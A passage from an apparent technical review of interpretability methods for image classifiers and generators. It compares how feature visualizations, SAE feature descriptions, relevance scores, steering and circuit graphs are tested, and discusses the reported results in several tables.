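More recent work tests whether people can predict where in an image a feature will respond. Colin and colleagues showed participants an SAE feature's synthetic visualization, nine photographs that activate it and heatmaps of where it responds. Participants then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. Each click was scored by how the activation at that point ranked within the photograph's heatmap, with 50 for average activation and 100 for the peak.

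| Model | Median score |
|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-B | 86 |
| Supervised ViT-S | 80.3 |
| CLIP | 79.7 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 | 71 |

All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size. When participants described features in words, they were most confident about DINOv2's, which they were worst at locating. People's sense that they understand a feature is evidently a poor guide to whether they can predict it.

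A click test has no second photograph, so participants can't succeed by choosing between classes. Knowing the label can still help them by leading them to click on the main object, much like the rule that scored 63% in the patch experiment. The score for always clicking on the main object would therefore be a more demanding baseline than average activation. Because participants saw the synthetic image, photographs and heatmaps together, the results don't show how much the generated image contributed. Gu and colleagues' test of their edited images, which used a language model as judge, is closer to the kind of test needed to resolve the dispute.

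Language models can also predict activations from text. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) cut photographs into patches and have a model caption each patch. A language model reads the captions and activations for five photographs that strongly activate a feature, and proposes what the feature responds to. Using only that description and the captions, a language model then predicts the activation of every patch in five other strongly activating photographs and five random ones. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

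Chiaburu and colleagues found that this score didn't correlate with the usual measures of SAE quality, and that those measures didn't correlate with one another either. Pach and colleagues had used one of these measures to show that SAE features respond to more focused sets of images, so a feature that responds to a focused set of images isn't necessarily predictable.

The random photographs usually come from other classes, so a class name could again raise the score somewhat. However, one of the datasets contains only birds, so the description "bird" helps much less there, and the model has to identify which birds or which parts of them activate the feature.

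### Turning a description back into images

Another way to test a description is to generate images from it and see whether the unit responds. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) gives the description to a text-to-image model as a prompt, then compares the unit's activations on the generated images with its activations on control photographs of random concepts. It uses two measures. The AUC is the probability that a random generated image activates the unit more than a random control does, so 0.5 is chance. The other measure is the difference between the two mean activations, scaled by the spread of the control activations.

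*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) turns this test into a search. It starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that score well for the neuron and five chosen at random. A language model uses the names and their scores to propose a new concept, a text-to-image model generates five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on those pictures is the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a broader summary, and LINE selects the highest-scoring concept. For one neuron, the search moved from "pool table" to "weightlifting".

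The researchers compared LINE with three other labelling methods on 100 neurons in each of six networks. They also measured how well each description predicts activations across a whole dataset of real photographs, using an image-text model to rate how well each photograph fits the description:

| Method | AUC | Correlation across the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 |
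| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.024 |
| DnD | 0.76 | 0.041 |

(A bug in DnD's original code lowered its scores on the two transformer networks.)

LINE scores best on both measures. Its descriptions nearly always produce images that activate the neuron, but they account for almost none of the variation in the neuron's response to ordinary photographs (second column). Some of that is unavoidable, because most photographs don't contain the concept and the image-text model's ratings are noisy, but it is still much easier to find something that activates a neuron than to predict how the neuron will respond.

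LINE's high AUC is also partly due to the setup, since LINE searches with the same image generator that the benchmark uses. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its AUC fell but stayed above that of the competing methods. They also note that neither of the benchmark's two measures passes all the published sanity checks for such scores.

Work on language models shows why it helps to test in both directions. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) reports eight SAE features that never responded to new text written to activate them, even though their descriptions scored above 0.9 on an automated interpretability test. For three of the eight, the cause may be how the generated passages began. The descriptions of the other five seem to fit the known examples but fail on new ones.

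The label shortcut can also affect prediction tests. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to the grass under every cow. Images generated from the description "cow" will probably show cows in pastures, and the unit will respond to the pasture. Few control photographs will contain a pasture, so the wrong description will get an excellent score. This is a real risk for LINE, because about three quarters of its winning descriptions come from the initial list of ImageNet class names.

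The remedy is again to hold everything else constant. Zaigrajew and colleagues do this for some neurons by removing only the named object from a photograph with an image editor. Removing a volcano or a steam train brought the matching neuron's activation close to zero, which is good evidence that those descriptions were right. Removing the cow would leave the grass unit's activation high and expose the mistake. The editor sometimes fails to remove the object or leaves artefacts behind, so a surprising result may come from the edit rather than the description.

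## What the unit, the label and the generator each put in the image

Prediction tests judge how useful a finished picture is. A viewer who wants to interpret the picture also needs to know where its contents came from. Under guided diffusion, the probability of an image x is

q(x) ∝ p_θ(x) exp(βs(x) + ηf_c(x))

where p_θ is the distribution of images that the diffusion model produces without guidance. The generator, the unit and the label each contribute one term. Supporters of the activation alone and supporters of label scores first part ways over the label term. It might make the same content easier to recognise, or it might replace that content with something else.

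### The shark experiment

Zhou and colleagues tested this on one SAE feature. They guided EnergyDPS with the feature's activation and with CLIP's rating of how well the image matched a fixed prompt. The prompt was a long description of a great white shark swimming in clear blue water, seen from slightly below, with its teeth showing and small fish around it. They then compared four images:

| Image | Activation s(x) | Prompt score f_c(x) |
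|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.80 | 4.21 |
| 2 | 16.67 | 10.14 |
| 3 | 17.74 | 31.34 |
| 4 | 16.07 | 40.80 |

The prompt score rises almost tenfold while the activation stays within about 10%, and the content of the images changes greatly. Zhou and colleagues call this change "object drift".

A second version replaced the prompt with a reference image y and used the score f_y(x) = −‖x − y‖², which is highest when every pixel matches. As the pixel error fell, the generated images came to look like y, again at about the same activation.

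If an image is nearly a copy of y and the feature still responds strongly, as in this second result, then either y excites the feature by itself or the small remaining differences do. Small differences could be enough, because a 256 × 256 colour image has about 197,000 pixel values, and faint changes to them can add up to a large change in activation. Measuring the feature's activation on y would show which explanation is right.

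The shark images raise the same issue. The fourth image has an activation of 16.07, so something in it must excite the feature, but a viewer cannot separate that from what the prompt added.

Nguyen and colleagues ran into a cruder version of the problem in 2016, when they tried to generate images that would activate two output neurons at once. When they added the two activations, one neuron often dominated. If "bell pepper" was easier to activate than "candle", the image showed a bell pepper with no candles. That failure is easy to catch because the candle neuron's activation stays low. In the shark experiment the activation stays high, so reporting it wouldn't reveal the drift.

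The 2016 experiment also offers some support for using a second score. Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty for unequal activations, which kept both neurons active. Combining "American lobster" with "candles" produced images of people eating a lobster from a plate. The researchers suggest that such combinations can reveal features a neuron responds to but that rarely appear when its activation alone is maximized. A label score might do the same for a hidden unit, as long as the viewer knows it was added.

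### How much would the images vary anyway?

Images with equal activation could differ in content even if only the unit drove them. Zhou and colleagues reason that such images should show broadly consistent content, but their own theory implies that the images keep the proportions they have in nature, so a feature that responds to mesh could produce a fence in one image and a strainer in the next. The experiment therefore needs a control with no target.

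Such a control would be easy to run. One could generate 50 images for the same feature with η = 0, keep those with activations between 16 and 18, and record their contents and shark scores. If the scores ranged from 3 to 12, the difference between the first two images in the table would be ordinary variation, but scores of 31 and 41 would probably still be unusually high.

The pilot that compared neurons with SAE features is a partial control, because it used four images per feature and no target label. For about a quarter of the SAE features, the images showed no clear shared concept. Images generated without a label are therefore often consistent, but not always. We can't tell from the pilot how consistent the images for the feature in the shark experiment would have been without a label.

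Activation level also affects what the image shows. Without any prompt, the tennis feature's images changed from courts at moderate activation to a ball at high activation. Someone who compared the two images without considering their activations could easily mistake this change for object drift.

Measurements on another feature, number 81, suggest that the mismatch in the shark experiment was small enough. Zhou and colleagues generated 2,000 images at each of several guidance strengths and compared each set with unguided images using the kernel inception distance (KID), a measure of how much two sets of images differ:

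| Mean activation | KID from unguided images |
|---|---|
| 0.001 (no guidance) | 0.32 |
| 6.17 | 29.7 |
| 10.28 | 49.5 |
| 16.17 | 64.7 |

Between the last two rows, KID rises by about 2.6 per unit of activation. At that rate, the largest activation gap among the shark images, 1.67, would correspond to a KID change of about 4. This estimate is rough because KID compares whole sets and the features differ, but it makes activation an unlikely explanation for a complete change of content.

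The choice of target is a more serious limitation. The first image reached full activation with a shark score of only 4.21, which suggests that the prompt had little to do with the feature. The distortion bound already implies that an unrelated target must change the explanation, so the experiment mostly illustrates the bound. The prompt also specified the viewpoint, the lighting and the other animals, none of which a class label requires.

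People who use label scores usually choose a class that the unit helps to predict, and take the score from the classifier they are studying, not from a second network such as CLIP. A fairer test would guide the images for a classifier's hidden unit with the log-likelihood of a class the unit contributes to, then with that of an unrelated class, at several values of η. The shark experiment shows that a target can dominate an explanation, but not how often a relevant label does so at the weights people use.

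### The prompt bottleneck

Leaving out the label score doesn't keep words out of the picture if the method searches over prompts. DiffExplainer and DEXTER can both optimise a unit's activation alone, but they can produce only the distributions p_θ(x|c) that some prompt c brings about. Zhou and colleagues call this restriction the prompt information bottleneck. For any such distribution q with mean activation of at least m, they prove that

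KL(q‖p_θ) ≥ KL(q_β‖p_θ) + KL(q‖q_β)

where q_β is the activation-only distribution with mean m. The proof reuses the identity that showed q_β to be the closest distribution to natural images. The last term is the price of the restriction, and it is zero only if some prompt produces q_β itself.

For example, suppose that 1 in 100 natural images shows wire mesh, that 40% of those are fences, 30% hen coops and 30% kitchen strainers, and that every image in the explanation must show mesh. The closest distribution to that of natural images keeps all three in their natural proportions and diverges from it by log 100, or about 4.6 nats. A prompt that yields only the fences diverges by log 250, or about 5.5 nats. The additional 0.9 nats comes from excluding the coops and strainers, which makes the explanation misleading because a viewer would conclude that the unit detects fences. This resembles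 object drift, although nobody added a label score.

The prompt "wire mesh" might produce all three objects and close the gap. The inequality holds for any restricted set of distributions, but it does not show how restrictive prompts are in practice. Zhou and colleagues argue that many SAE features are too fine-grained to put into words, which is plausible but needs evidence for each feature.

Their main evidence is feature 9863, which seems to respond to wing-like patterns. They compared EnergyDPS with the two prompt methods and with MACO, a method that optimises the image directly. QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic measures of image quality that need no reference image:

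| Method | What it optimises | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | The image | 14.65 | 0.38 | 8.16 |
| DiffExplainer | A prompt's embedding | 16.53 | 0.40 | 3.89 |
| DEXTER | A prompt's words | 1.4 | – | – |
| EnergyDPS | The diffusion process | 15.81 | 0.73 | 8.86 |

DEXTER clearly failed here, but language may not have been the cause. DiffExplainer reached the highest activation, and both prompt methods normally use a version of Stable Diffusion, so the image generator can produce pictures that activate this feature. The failure must come from either the restriction to real words or the search for them.

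The search is a plausible cause, because the gradient it follows is weak. Zhou and colleagues found it unstable, and the figure of 1.4 comes from one run on one feature. Carnemolla and colleagues used one-word prompts for hidden neurons. When they tested such prompts on classes, the classifier recognised the target in 44% of the images, compared with 75% for longer prompts. Their hidden neurons came from a classifier's last hidden layer, where features are more likely to match things with names.

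One could separate the two causes by measuring the feature's activation on images generated from a few human-written prompts about feathers and wings. If the activation reached 15, suitable words would exist and DEXTER would have failed to find them.

The evidence on DiffExplainer concerns how its images look. Zhou and colleagues report that for many features, its images drift towards different subjects from those in the top photographs and the other methods' images. Over 100 random features, DiffExplainer averaged 0.33 on QualiCLIP and EnergyDPS averaged 0.58, but their NRQM scores were almost identical, at 6.75 and 6.78.

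The comparison changes the image generator as well as the search method. DiffExplainer used Stable Diffusion 1.5, while EnergyDPS used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues argue that this puts EnergyDPS at a disadvantage, because diffusion models without text conditioning usually fit their data less well. But the top photographs also came from ImageNet, which gives an ImageNet generator an advantage in producing images that resemble them. Running EnergyDPS on Stable Diffusion's image distribution would remove this ambiguity.

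### What the generator already knows

EnergyDPS avoids prompts, but its images still depend on p_θ. When two images have the same activation, the generator alone determines which is more likely to appear. About 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so the images generated for a unit that responds equally to all fur will probably show more dogs than a random sample of furry things would. The argument that q_β keeps natural proportions holds only to the extent that the generator's training images have those proportions.

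Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of the generator by replacing the ImageNet model with one trained on 70,000 photographs of faces:

| Method and generator | QualiCLIP | NRQM |
|---|---|---|
| EnergyDPS, ImageNet | 0.579 | 6.782 |
| EnergyDPS, faces only | 0.479 | 6.742 |
| DiffExplainer | 0.326 | 6.746 |
| MACO | 0.423 | 4.487 |

They describe the drop as noticeable and conclude that a narrow generator can distort an explanation. The first score fell by 17%, but the second by less than 1%. A generator trained only on faces is poorly suited to showing mesh or tennis courts, yet it outscored DiffExplainer on QualiCLIP and nearly matched it on NRQM.

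I would expect a much larger drop from any measure of whether the explanations were right.

Both scores measure how a picture looks, and a clear portrait looks good whatever the feature responds to. The comparison also leaves out how strongly the face images activated the feature.

Two other checks would better show how much the generator contributes to the images. One is to compare guided images with unguided images from the same generator. If dogs appear in 12% of the unguided images and 13% of the guided ones, the dogs are weak evidence about the unit. The other is to repeat the generation with a different broad generator and trust mainly the content that appears both times.

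### Does a text-to-image model also show its training data?

Pennisi and colleagues criticise Nguyen and colleagues' 2016 method on these grounds. For CaffeNet's "ostrich" output, the older generator produces whole ostriches, while DiffExplainer's images emphasise the legs. For "flagpole", DiffExplainer's images show the US flag. As with the bees, Pennisi and colleagues blame the older generator's training images, and they argue that text embeddings provide a wider space in which biases become visible.

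Nguyen and colleagues anticipated part of this complaint. They trained three networks on 2,000 classes each, half of them ordinary ImageNet classes and half made from altered copies of the photographs. For the altered classes, they cut the photographs into quarters and shuffled them in one network, swapped the colour channels in another, and blurred the photographs in the third. The generator mostly produced ordinary pictures for units of ordinary classes, and jumbled, miscoloured or blurry ones for units of altered classes. They used the same generator throughout, so these differences must come from the units.

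The researchers also tested classes whose pictures seldom showed the whole object. For example, only 2% of the "school bus" photographs showed the bus in a standard full view. The researchers moved the full-view photographs into a separate class, added copies of them and retrained the network. The images generated for the new class's unit then showed whole buses with wheels and windows.

These results show that the older generator can reveal a unit's preferences about layout, colour and sharpness, but not that it would leave out a bee when a classifier relies on flowers, so that part of the complaint still stands. The older generator also works best for CaffeNet, the network whose features it was trained to turn back into images. Its pictures are worse for GoogLeNet and even worse for a ResNet, and a viewer could easily blame the network for a fault of the generator.

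Text-to-image models have far larger training sets, but the same complaint applies to them. Carnemolla and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for 100 pictures of each of 30 classes, using only the class name, and counted how many the robust ResNet-50 classified correctly:

| Class name in the prompt | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Lion, tiger, cello | 100 each |
| Snorkel mask | 41 |
| Space bar | 6 |
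| Puck, howler monkey, balance beam | 0 each |

Adding phrases about ice hockey and clashing players to the "puck" prompt raised the count from 0 to 79. The classifier may rely on the rink and the players, or Stable Diffusion may draw hockey pucks so poorly that the classifier needs the rest of the scene to recognize them. Photographs of a puck on a plain table would help distinguish these explanations, but more generated pictures would not.

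DiffExplainer's flowers for "bee" are ambiguous in the same way. The search may have produced flowers because Stable Diffusion generates them more readily than a bee that CaffeNet recognises. Pennisi and colleagues also acknowledge that their search sometimes gets stuck, depending on the random starting point.

When the classifier relies on the object itself, the class name alone works almost as well as DEXTER's prompts. In the 15 classes with only core features, prompts with just the name succeeded 86% of the time and DEXTER's prompts 88%. In the 15 classes with only spurious features, the rates were 43% and 63%. DEXTER's search therefore adds most for classes with spurious features, and its pictures are also most informative about the classifier in those cases.

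Carnemolla and colleagues also checked whether biases in the language model or the image generator affect the results. When they started the search from misleading words, such as "lion" for the class "tiger", the average success rate was 77%, compared with 75% from ordinary starting points. The search evidently recovers from a bad start. But the image generator, Stable Diffusion, was the same in both conditions, so the test can't reveal its biases. Repeated runs with fresh noise also gave similar success rates, but a consistent bias in the generator would produce the same result.

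### Generating from a whole feature map

A generator contributes less when the network gives it more information. Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025), in *FeatInv*, demonstrate this with a diffusion model that takes a network's feature map as input. There is no score to maximise. The model learns to produce natural images that the network would represent in the same way as a given photograph:

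1. Run a photograph through a classifier and save the last feature map before pooling. For a ResNet-50, this is 2,048 numbers at each of 7 × 7 positions.
2. Enlarge the map and pass it through a small convolutional network, so that it fits the diffusion model's internal format.
3. Feed the result into a trainable copy of parts of the diffusion model, whose outputs are added to those of the frozen original. This design is called a ControlNet.
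4. Train the copy on ImageNet with the usual task of removing noise. The text prompt asks only for "a high-quality, detailed, and professional image" and names no object.

Neukirch and colleagues reconstructed 10,000 validation photographs for each of three classifiers. They measured the cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed feature maps, and how often the classifier's top prediction for the reconstruction matched its top prediction for the original. They also trained versions that received only the average of the map over all positions:

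| Classifier | Similarity, full map | Similarity, averaged map | Same top prediction, full map | Same top prediction, averaged map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 63% | 22% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 0.18 | 76% | 18% |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 81% | 23% |

Averaging the maps removes information about where things are, so the generator has to supply it. The full maps worked best with weak text guidance, at a setting of 1.75, while the averaged maps needed a setting of 8 to produce natural-looking images. A ResNet-50's full map contains about 100,000 numbers, and averaging reduces it to 2,048. An explanation of a single unit starts from one number, so the generator has to supply nearly everything else in the picture.

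Matching predictions are weak evidence that an image reflects the network's features, because images generated from a label alone can also do well on this measure. As a baseline, Neukirch and colleagues gave the diffusion model prompts with the class name and a broader category, but no feature map. The classifiers' top predictions matched the named class for 68% of these images with ResNet-50, 71% with ConvNeXt and 72% with SwinV2. The ResNet-50 figure is higher than the 63% for images made from its own feature maps, though the two tests use slightly different targets.

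Swapping the classifiers supports the same conclusion. ResNet-50 gave the expected top prediction for 77% of the images made from SwinV2's features, compared with 63% of those made from its own. Neukirch and colleagues take the good transfer between models as a sign of robustness. It also means the measure mainly reflects how recognisable the object is, and is weak evidence about the particular network that supplied the features.

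The similarity scores also depend partly on the generator. Neukirch and colleagues attribute ResNet-50's low scores mainly to its older style of representation. But when they replaced the small convolutional network in step 2 with a different design, SwinV2's similarity fell from 0.57 to 0.37, below ResNet-50's, although SwinV2 itself had not changed.

The best use of FeatInv for explaining part of a network is to compare pairs of images. Neukirch and colleagues split a feature map φ into components φ_i, one for each concept, and weaken concept c to a quarter of its strength:

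φ′ = Σ_{i≠c} φ_i + 0.25φ_c

One method generates an image from φ and another from φ′ with the same random noise, then measures how much each pixel changes. It repeats this with five noise samples and takes the median change. For photographs of indigo buntings, a small blue bird, three concepts in ConvNeXt changed the sky and background, the bird's head and breast, and the branches and leaves. Anything the generator adds to both images cancels out, which is a major advantage over using a single image.

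The generator can still affect the difference between the images. If it has learned that a certain bird usually sits among leaves, weakening the bird concept may change the leaves too. An edited feature map may also be unlike any the generator was trained on. Neukirch and colleagues suspect that this is why weakening concepts worked better than strengthening them, and they call for a way to detect such maps. Running the second image back through the classifier would show whether concept c has weakened while the others have stayed the same.

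## What activates a unit and what the unit does to the output

Neukirch and colleagues weaken a concept inside a feature map and observe how a generated picture changes. This shows what the concept contributes to the picture, but not how the classifier uses it. The dispute over label scores often involves the same distinction, because a unit's "mechanism" can mean either what the unit detects (which images raise its activation) or how the network uses it (how its value changes the output). Zhou and colleagues mostly mean detection, while people who audit a classifier usually need to know about use.

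### One activation, three roles

Take an invented unit in a classifier's last hidden layer that detects round buttons and has activation 4 on some photograph. It adds its activation times a weight to each class's logit. To keep the example simple, suppose that everything else in the network adds zero:

| Class | Weight | Added to the logit | Probability | Probability with the unit set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
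| Remote control | 0.5 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Laptop | −0.3 | −1.2 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Zebra | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.33 |

The same intrinsic score of 4 is evidence for one class, evidence against another and no evidence about the third, zebra, although the zebra probability still changes because softmax normalises the scores across all classes. An image that maximises the unit's activation would show round buttons for all three classes and would not reveal the weights.

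*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar real case in the image classifier VGG-16. Four channels in one layer all responded to buttons and keys. Two that preferred round buttons supported "remote control" and counted against "laptop", while one that preferred keyboard layouts did the reverse. The fourth was active on photographs of both classes but contributed almost nothing to either, and mattered instead for "typewriter keyboard".

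In language models, what activates a feature can differ even more from what the feature does to the output. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a feature that activates on words such as "on" but mainly makes the model produce phrases such as "based on".

### Dividing an output among units

A relevance score measures a unit's role for one class on one image. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which VITAL applies to hidden units, can also start from a class's logit. If neuron j has relevance R_j, each neuron i that feeds into it receives

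R_{i←j} = (a_i w_ij / Σ_k a_k w_kj) R_j

where a_i is the activation of neuron i and w_ij is its weight into neuron j. A unit's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from all the neurons it feeds. In the last layer this is just activation times weight, so the round-button unit has relevances of 2, −1.2 and 0.

In earlier layers, a unit's relevance also depends on what the other units are doing. Suppose two units feed a neuron with weights 1 and −1, and the neuron outputs zero whenever the sum is negative. If the neuron's relevance equals its output, the formula gives:

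| First unit | Second unit | Neuron's output | Relevance of the first unit | Relevance of the second unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| 8 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both units are far more active in the second row, yet neither has any relevance. Achtibat and colleagues use a similar example to argue that the images that activate a unit most may be ones where the network doesn't use it.

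The second row also shows a weakness of relevance scores. The second unit has a relevance of zero, but it is keeping the neuron off, and setting the unit to zero would raise the neuron's output from 0 to 8. Relevance scores divide up the output that the network produced, so they aren't always a good guide to what would happen if a unit changed.

### Choosing photographs by relevance

Concept relevance propagation, the method that Achtibat and colleagues introduced, restricts the backward pass to the relevance that flows through a chosen unit. This produces a heatmap of where in the image that unit's contribution to a class comes from. They also rank photographs by a unit's relevance instead of its activation, and the two rankings can give very different impressions of the same unit:

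| Unit | Photographs with the highest activation | Photographs with the highest relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Channel 350 of a VGG-16 | Brightly coloured cars, bananas and artichokes | Alligators, crocodiles and limousines, mostly grey |
| Channel 361 of another VGG-16 | Thin white lines, such as whiskers and spider webs | White written characters |
| A first-layer filter of a bird classifier | Green areas | Yellow areas |

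Channel 350 seems to detect a coarse pattern that the network uses mainly for reptile scales. It was most relevant on a photograph of an alligator, where it accounted for 5.1% of the total absolute relevance in its layer and ranked second among the channels. A photograph of an ambulance activated it most, but there it accounted for 0.8% and ranked 27th.

The written characters for channel 361 were watermarks, which appear on training photographs of "safe", "whistle", "can opener" and several other classes. The same channel helps the network recognise a puma's whiskers, so it is a shortcut for some classes and a legitimate feature for others. Someone who saw only the white lines would have had little reason to suspect the shortcut. Achtibat and colleagues then took one photograph of a safe and zeroed the 20 channels most relevant to its watermark, one after another. The channels had helped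 the classification, but the network could still recognise the safe without them.

Across the VGG-16 layers the researchers tested, the overlap between the two sets of photographs was below 0.3, where 1 means identical sets. The relevance sets also depended less on how the researchers pooled a channel's values. For one channel, three of the four rankings produced maritime scenes, but ranking by the largest single activation produced dogs' legs. EnergyDPS requires the same kind of pooling choice, so its images may also be sensitive to it.

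The activation photographs still correctly show what excites the unit most. But relevance photographs also have a drawback: they tend to come from the classes the unit supports and include whatever else is typical of those classes, so a viewer may notice an alligator and miss its scales. For a last-layer unit with a positive weight, ranking by relevance to one fixed class gives the same order as ranking by activation. The rankings differ only when there are later layers between the unit and the output, or when the researcher scores each photograph for its own class.

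Some evidence suggests that relevance helps people judge what a network uses. Achtibat and colleagues trained one classifier to rely on a black border around the image and another to ignore it. Participants who saw concept heatmaps and photographs chosen by relevance correctly recognised reliance on the border 89% of the time and lack of reliance 73% of the time. With Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, the figures were 75% and 53%. No group saw photographs chosen by activation, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the choice of photographs contributed.

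### One score per unit, or one per unit and class

*Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) directly compares activation and relevance scores in genomics. For each input, a unit gets either one activation score, which is its strongest response anywhere in the DNA sequence, or one relevance score for each class. The paper tests whether a unit's scores contain information about the differences between classes that the other units in the layer don't provide. The procedure starts with large clusters of units and works down to single units, limiting the chance of any false selection to 5%.

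The researchers first simulated data in which they knew the right answer. They inserted 32 short patterns at random into DNA sequences and built a network with one unit for each pattern. Half the patterns affected four measured responses, which play the role of classes, and the network's outputs used half the units. The two halves overlapped only partly:

| Units | Does the pattern affect the measured responses? | Does the network use the unit? | Selected by activation? | Selected by relevance? |
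|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 9–16 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 17–24 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 25–32 | No | No | No | No |

With at least 2,000 sequences, the procedure found nearly all the units it was meant to find. Activations can be a misleading guide to what a network uses. For example, the activations of units 9–16 carry information about the responses, but the network does not use them.

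Units 17–24 are the shortcuts, and neither test selects them. Both tests are designed to compare a unit's scores with the measured responses, not with the network's output. Ranking units by the size of their relevance does select some shortcuts, which the researchers count as errors. But a shortcut that the network uses is part of its mechanism, and often the part that someone studying how the classifier works most wants to find.

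The researchers also applied the procedure to a trained network that predicts how accessible stretches of zebrafish DNA are in 12 cell types. The procedure selected 112 of the network's 352 units, many of which matched known protein-binding patterns. They used only relevance scores for this network, so the evidence for the contrast between activation and relevance comes only from the simulation, and nobody has repeated that comparison with images.

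### Steering a unit

Unlike computing relevance scores, steering changes a unit's value and then runs the rest of the network. For an SAE feature, researchers usually add a multiple of its decoder direction d to the layer's activations, h ← h + αd. Ablation removes the unit's contribution, typically by setting its value to zero. In the three-class example, steering the unit from 4 to 6 adds 1 to the remote control logit and subtracts 0.6 from the laptop logit. The image hasn't changed, so the change to the unit must have caused the difference.

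Steering doesn't show which inputs activate a unit. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* compares steered images with optimised ones for features inside Stable Diffusion. One SAE feature's optimised images showed strokes running from top left to bottom right, and the dataset images that activated it shared only a diagonal composition. Steering the same feature produced a less informative grey-beige stroke pattern. Steering a feature that responds to human figures mostly produced plain grey-blue images.

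This evidence comes from a handful of features judged by eye. The steering strength may also have caused the grey images. For SAE features, the researchers tuned it to 500 times the feature's largest activation in the training data. Steering that strong could overwhelm the model, in which case the grey images are weak evidence of the feature's normal effect. The steered images were still useful as the starting point for the optimisation, which collapsed into noise without them.

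### Asking a language model what it sees

In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) explain visual features in words, without generating images. They use models that join a vision encoder to a language model. They give the encoder a blank white image, add one SAE feature's direction at every position, and ask the language model to describe the image. For comparison, the language model also describes each feature from the five photographs that activate it most. A hybrid method gives the model those five photographs and steers the feature at the same time.

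They score the descriptions in four ways:

- Overlap: how well the region that matches the description coincides with the region where the feature is active.
- AUC: the same measure as in CoSy, here comparing images generated from the description with random photographs.
- Activation: the feature's average activation on those generated images.
- CLIP: how well the description matches the active regions of the top photographs.

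These are the results for middle-layer features, with the inactive parts of the top photographs covered:

| Model | Method | Overlap | AUC | Activation | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Steering | 0.211 | 0.675 | 0.324 | 0.186 |
| Gemma 3 | Top photographs | 0.211 | 0.723 | 0.330 | 0.190 |
| Gemma 3 | Hybrid | 0.216 | 0.788 | 0.461 | 0.193 |
| InternVL3 | Steering | 0.220 | 0.655 | 0.141 | 0.191 |
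| InternVL3 | Top photographs | 0.224 | 0.768 | 0.187 | 0.199 |
| InternVL3 | Hybrid | 0.228 | 0.823 | 0.254 | 0.199 |

Steering alone does worst on most measures, but it scores much higher than random directions, so it does capture some information about the features. The hybrid's gains are large on the two measures that use generated images and small on the others.

All four measures concern what activates the feature, so steering gets no credit for correctly describing an effect that differs from the trigger. For a feature like the one that fires on "on" and produces "based on", steering would score badly even if it described the effect perfectly. The table therefore shows that steering is a weaker guide than photographs to what a feature detects, but adds useful information to them. How well steering describes what the feature does to the output remains untested.

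Ferrando and colleagues claim that steering's main advantage is avoiding contextual bias, in which a description names something that merely accompanies the feature. In one example, the top photographs led to a description of a bird on a branch, while steering led to a description of tangled branches with berries. They examined the 300 features where the two methods' overlap scores differed most. With InternVL3, descriptions from top photographs named an animal for 125 features where descriptions from steering named background. The hybrid method still did so for 117.

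Those numbers don't measure how common the bias is, because the researchers picked features on which the methods disagreed. A simpler remedy is to cover the inactive regions instead of marking the active ones with heatmaps, which reduced the errors from 125 to 19.

Covering parts of an image based on where a feature is active can hide what activated it. In a vision transformer, information moves between patches, so the active patch may not contain the cause. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) gives the example of a "despair" feature that was most active on a patch of bare floor. Tracing the activation back to the pixels showed that spilled pills elsewhere in the image had caused it. A mask based on activation could have hidden the pills and left the floor.

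A blank image is also an odd choice for studying a unit's effect, because the unit would normally be inactive there. *From Input to Output* (2026), which studies language models, intervenes only in contexts where the feature already fires, and tests descriptions against both inputs and outputs. Gu and colleagues combine both kinds of evidence for vision features by showing their edited images alongside photographs that activate the feature strongly or weakly, but their prediction test measures only detection.

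### Checking claimed links in the original model

Researchers can also use interventions to test a proposed account of a network's internal connections. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trace how features in the image generator FLUX.1 influence one another. They replace parts of the network with transcoders, whose features are easier to interpret, and calculate how much each feature contributes to later ones to produce a graph of predicted links.

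Such a graph could describe the replacement accurately and the original network badly. To find out, Mazur and colleagues went back to the original:

1. They took 86 graphs, each explaining one target feature, and selected the 30 most influential feature nodes in each.
2. They removed one of these features from the original network by subtracting its contribution at the position where it was active.
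3. They measured how much the inputs to the other 29 features changed, and repeated this for all 30. That gives 870 ordered pairs per graph.
4. They compared the ranking of the measured changes with the ranking of the predicted influences.

The average rank correlation was 0.68 for graphs of image features and 0.55 for graphs of text features, with individual graphs ranging from 0.32 to 0.90. This suggests that the graphs capture a good part of what happens in the original network, but pairs with similar predictions sometimes differed tenfold in their measured effects. The test also compares only the sizes of effects, so a link that the graph marks as suppressing its target would pass even if it excited it. The 86 targets came from the researchers' own case studies, so they may not be typical.

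The direction of one link got a separate test. A text feature that fires on the word "dog" had negative links to cat features, which suggests that it keeps cats out of pictures of dogs. The researchers intervened on 36 images for each condition:

| Intervention on a dog prompt | Images in which a cat appeared |
|---|---|
| Reverse the suppressing feature | 0 of 36 |
| Suppress the dog features strongly | 1 of 36 |
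| Suppress the dog features less strongly and reverse the suppressing feature | 13 of 36 |

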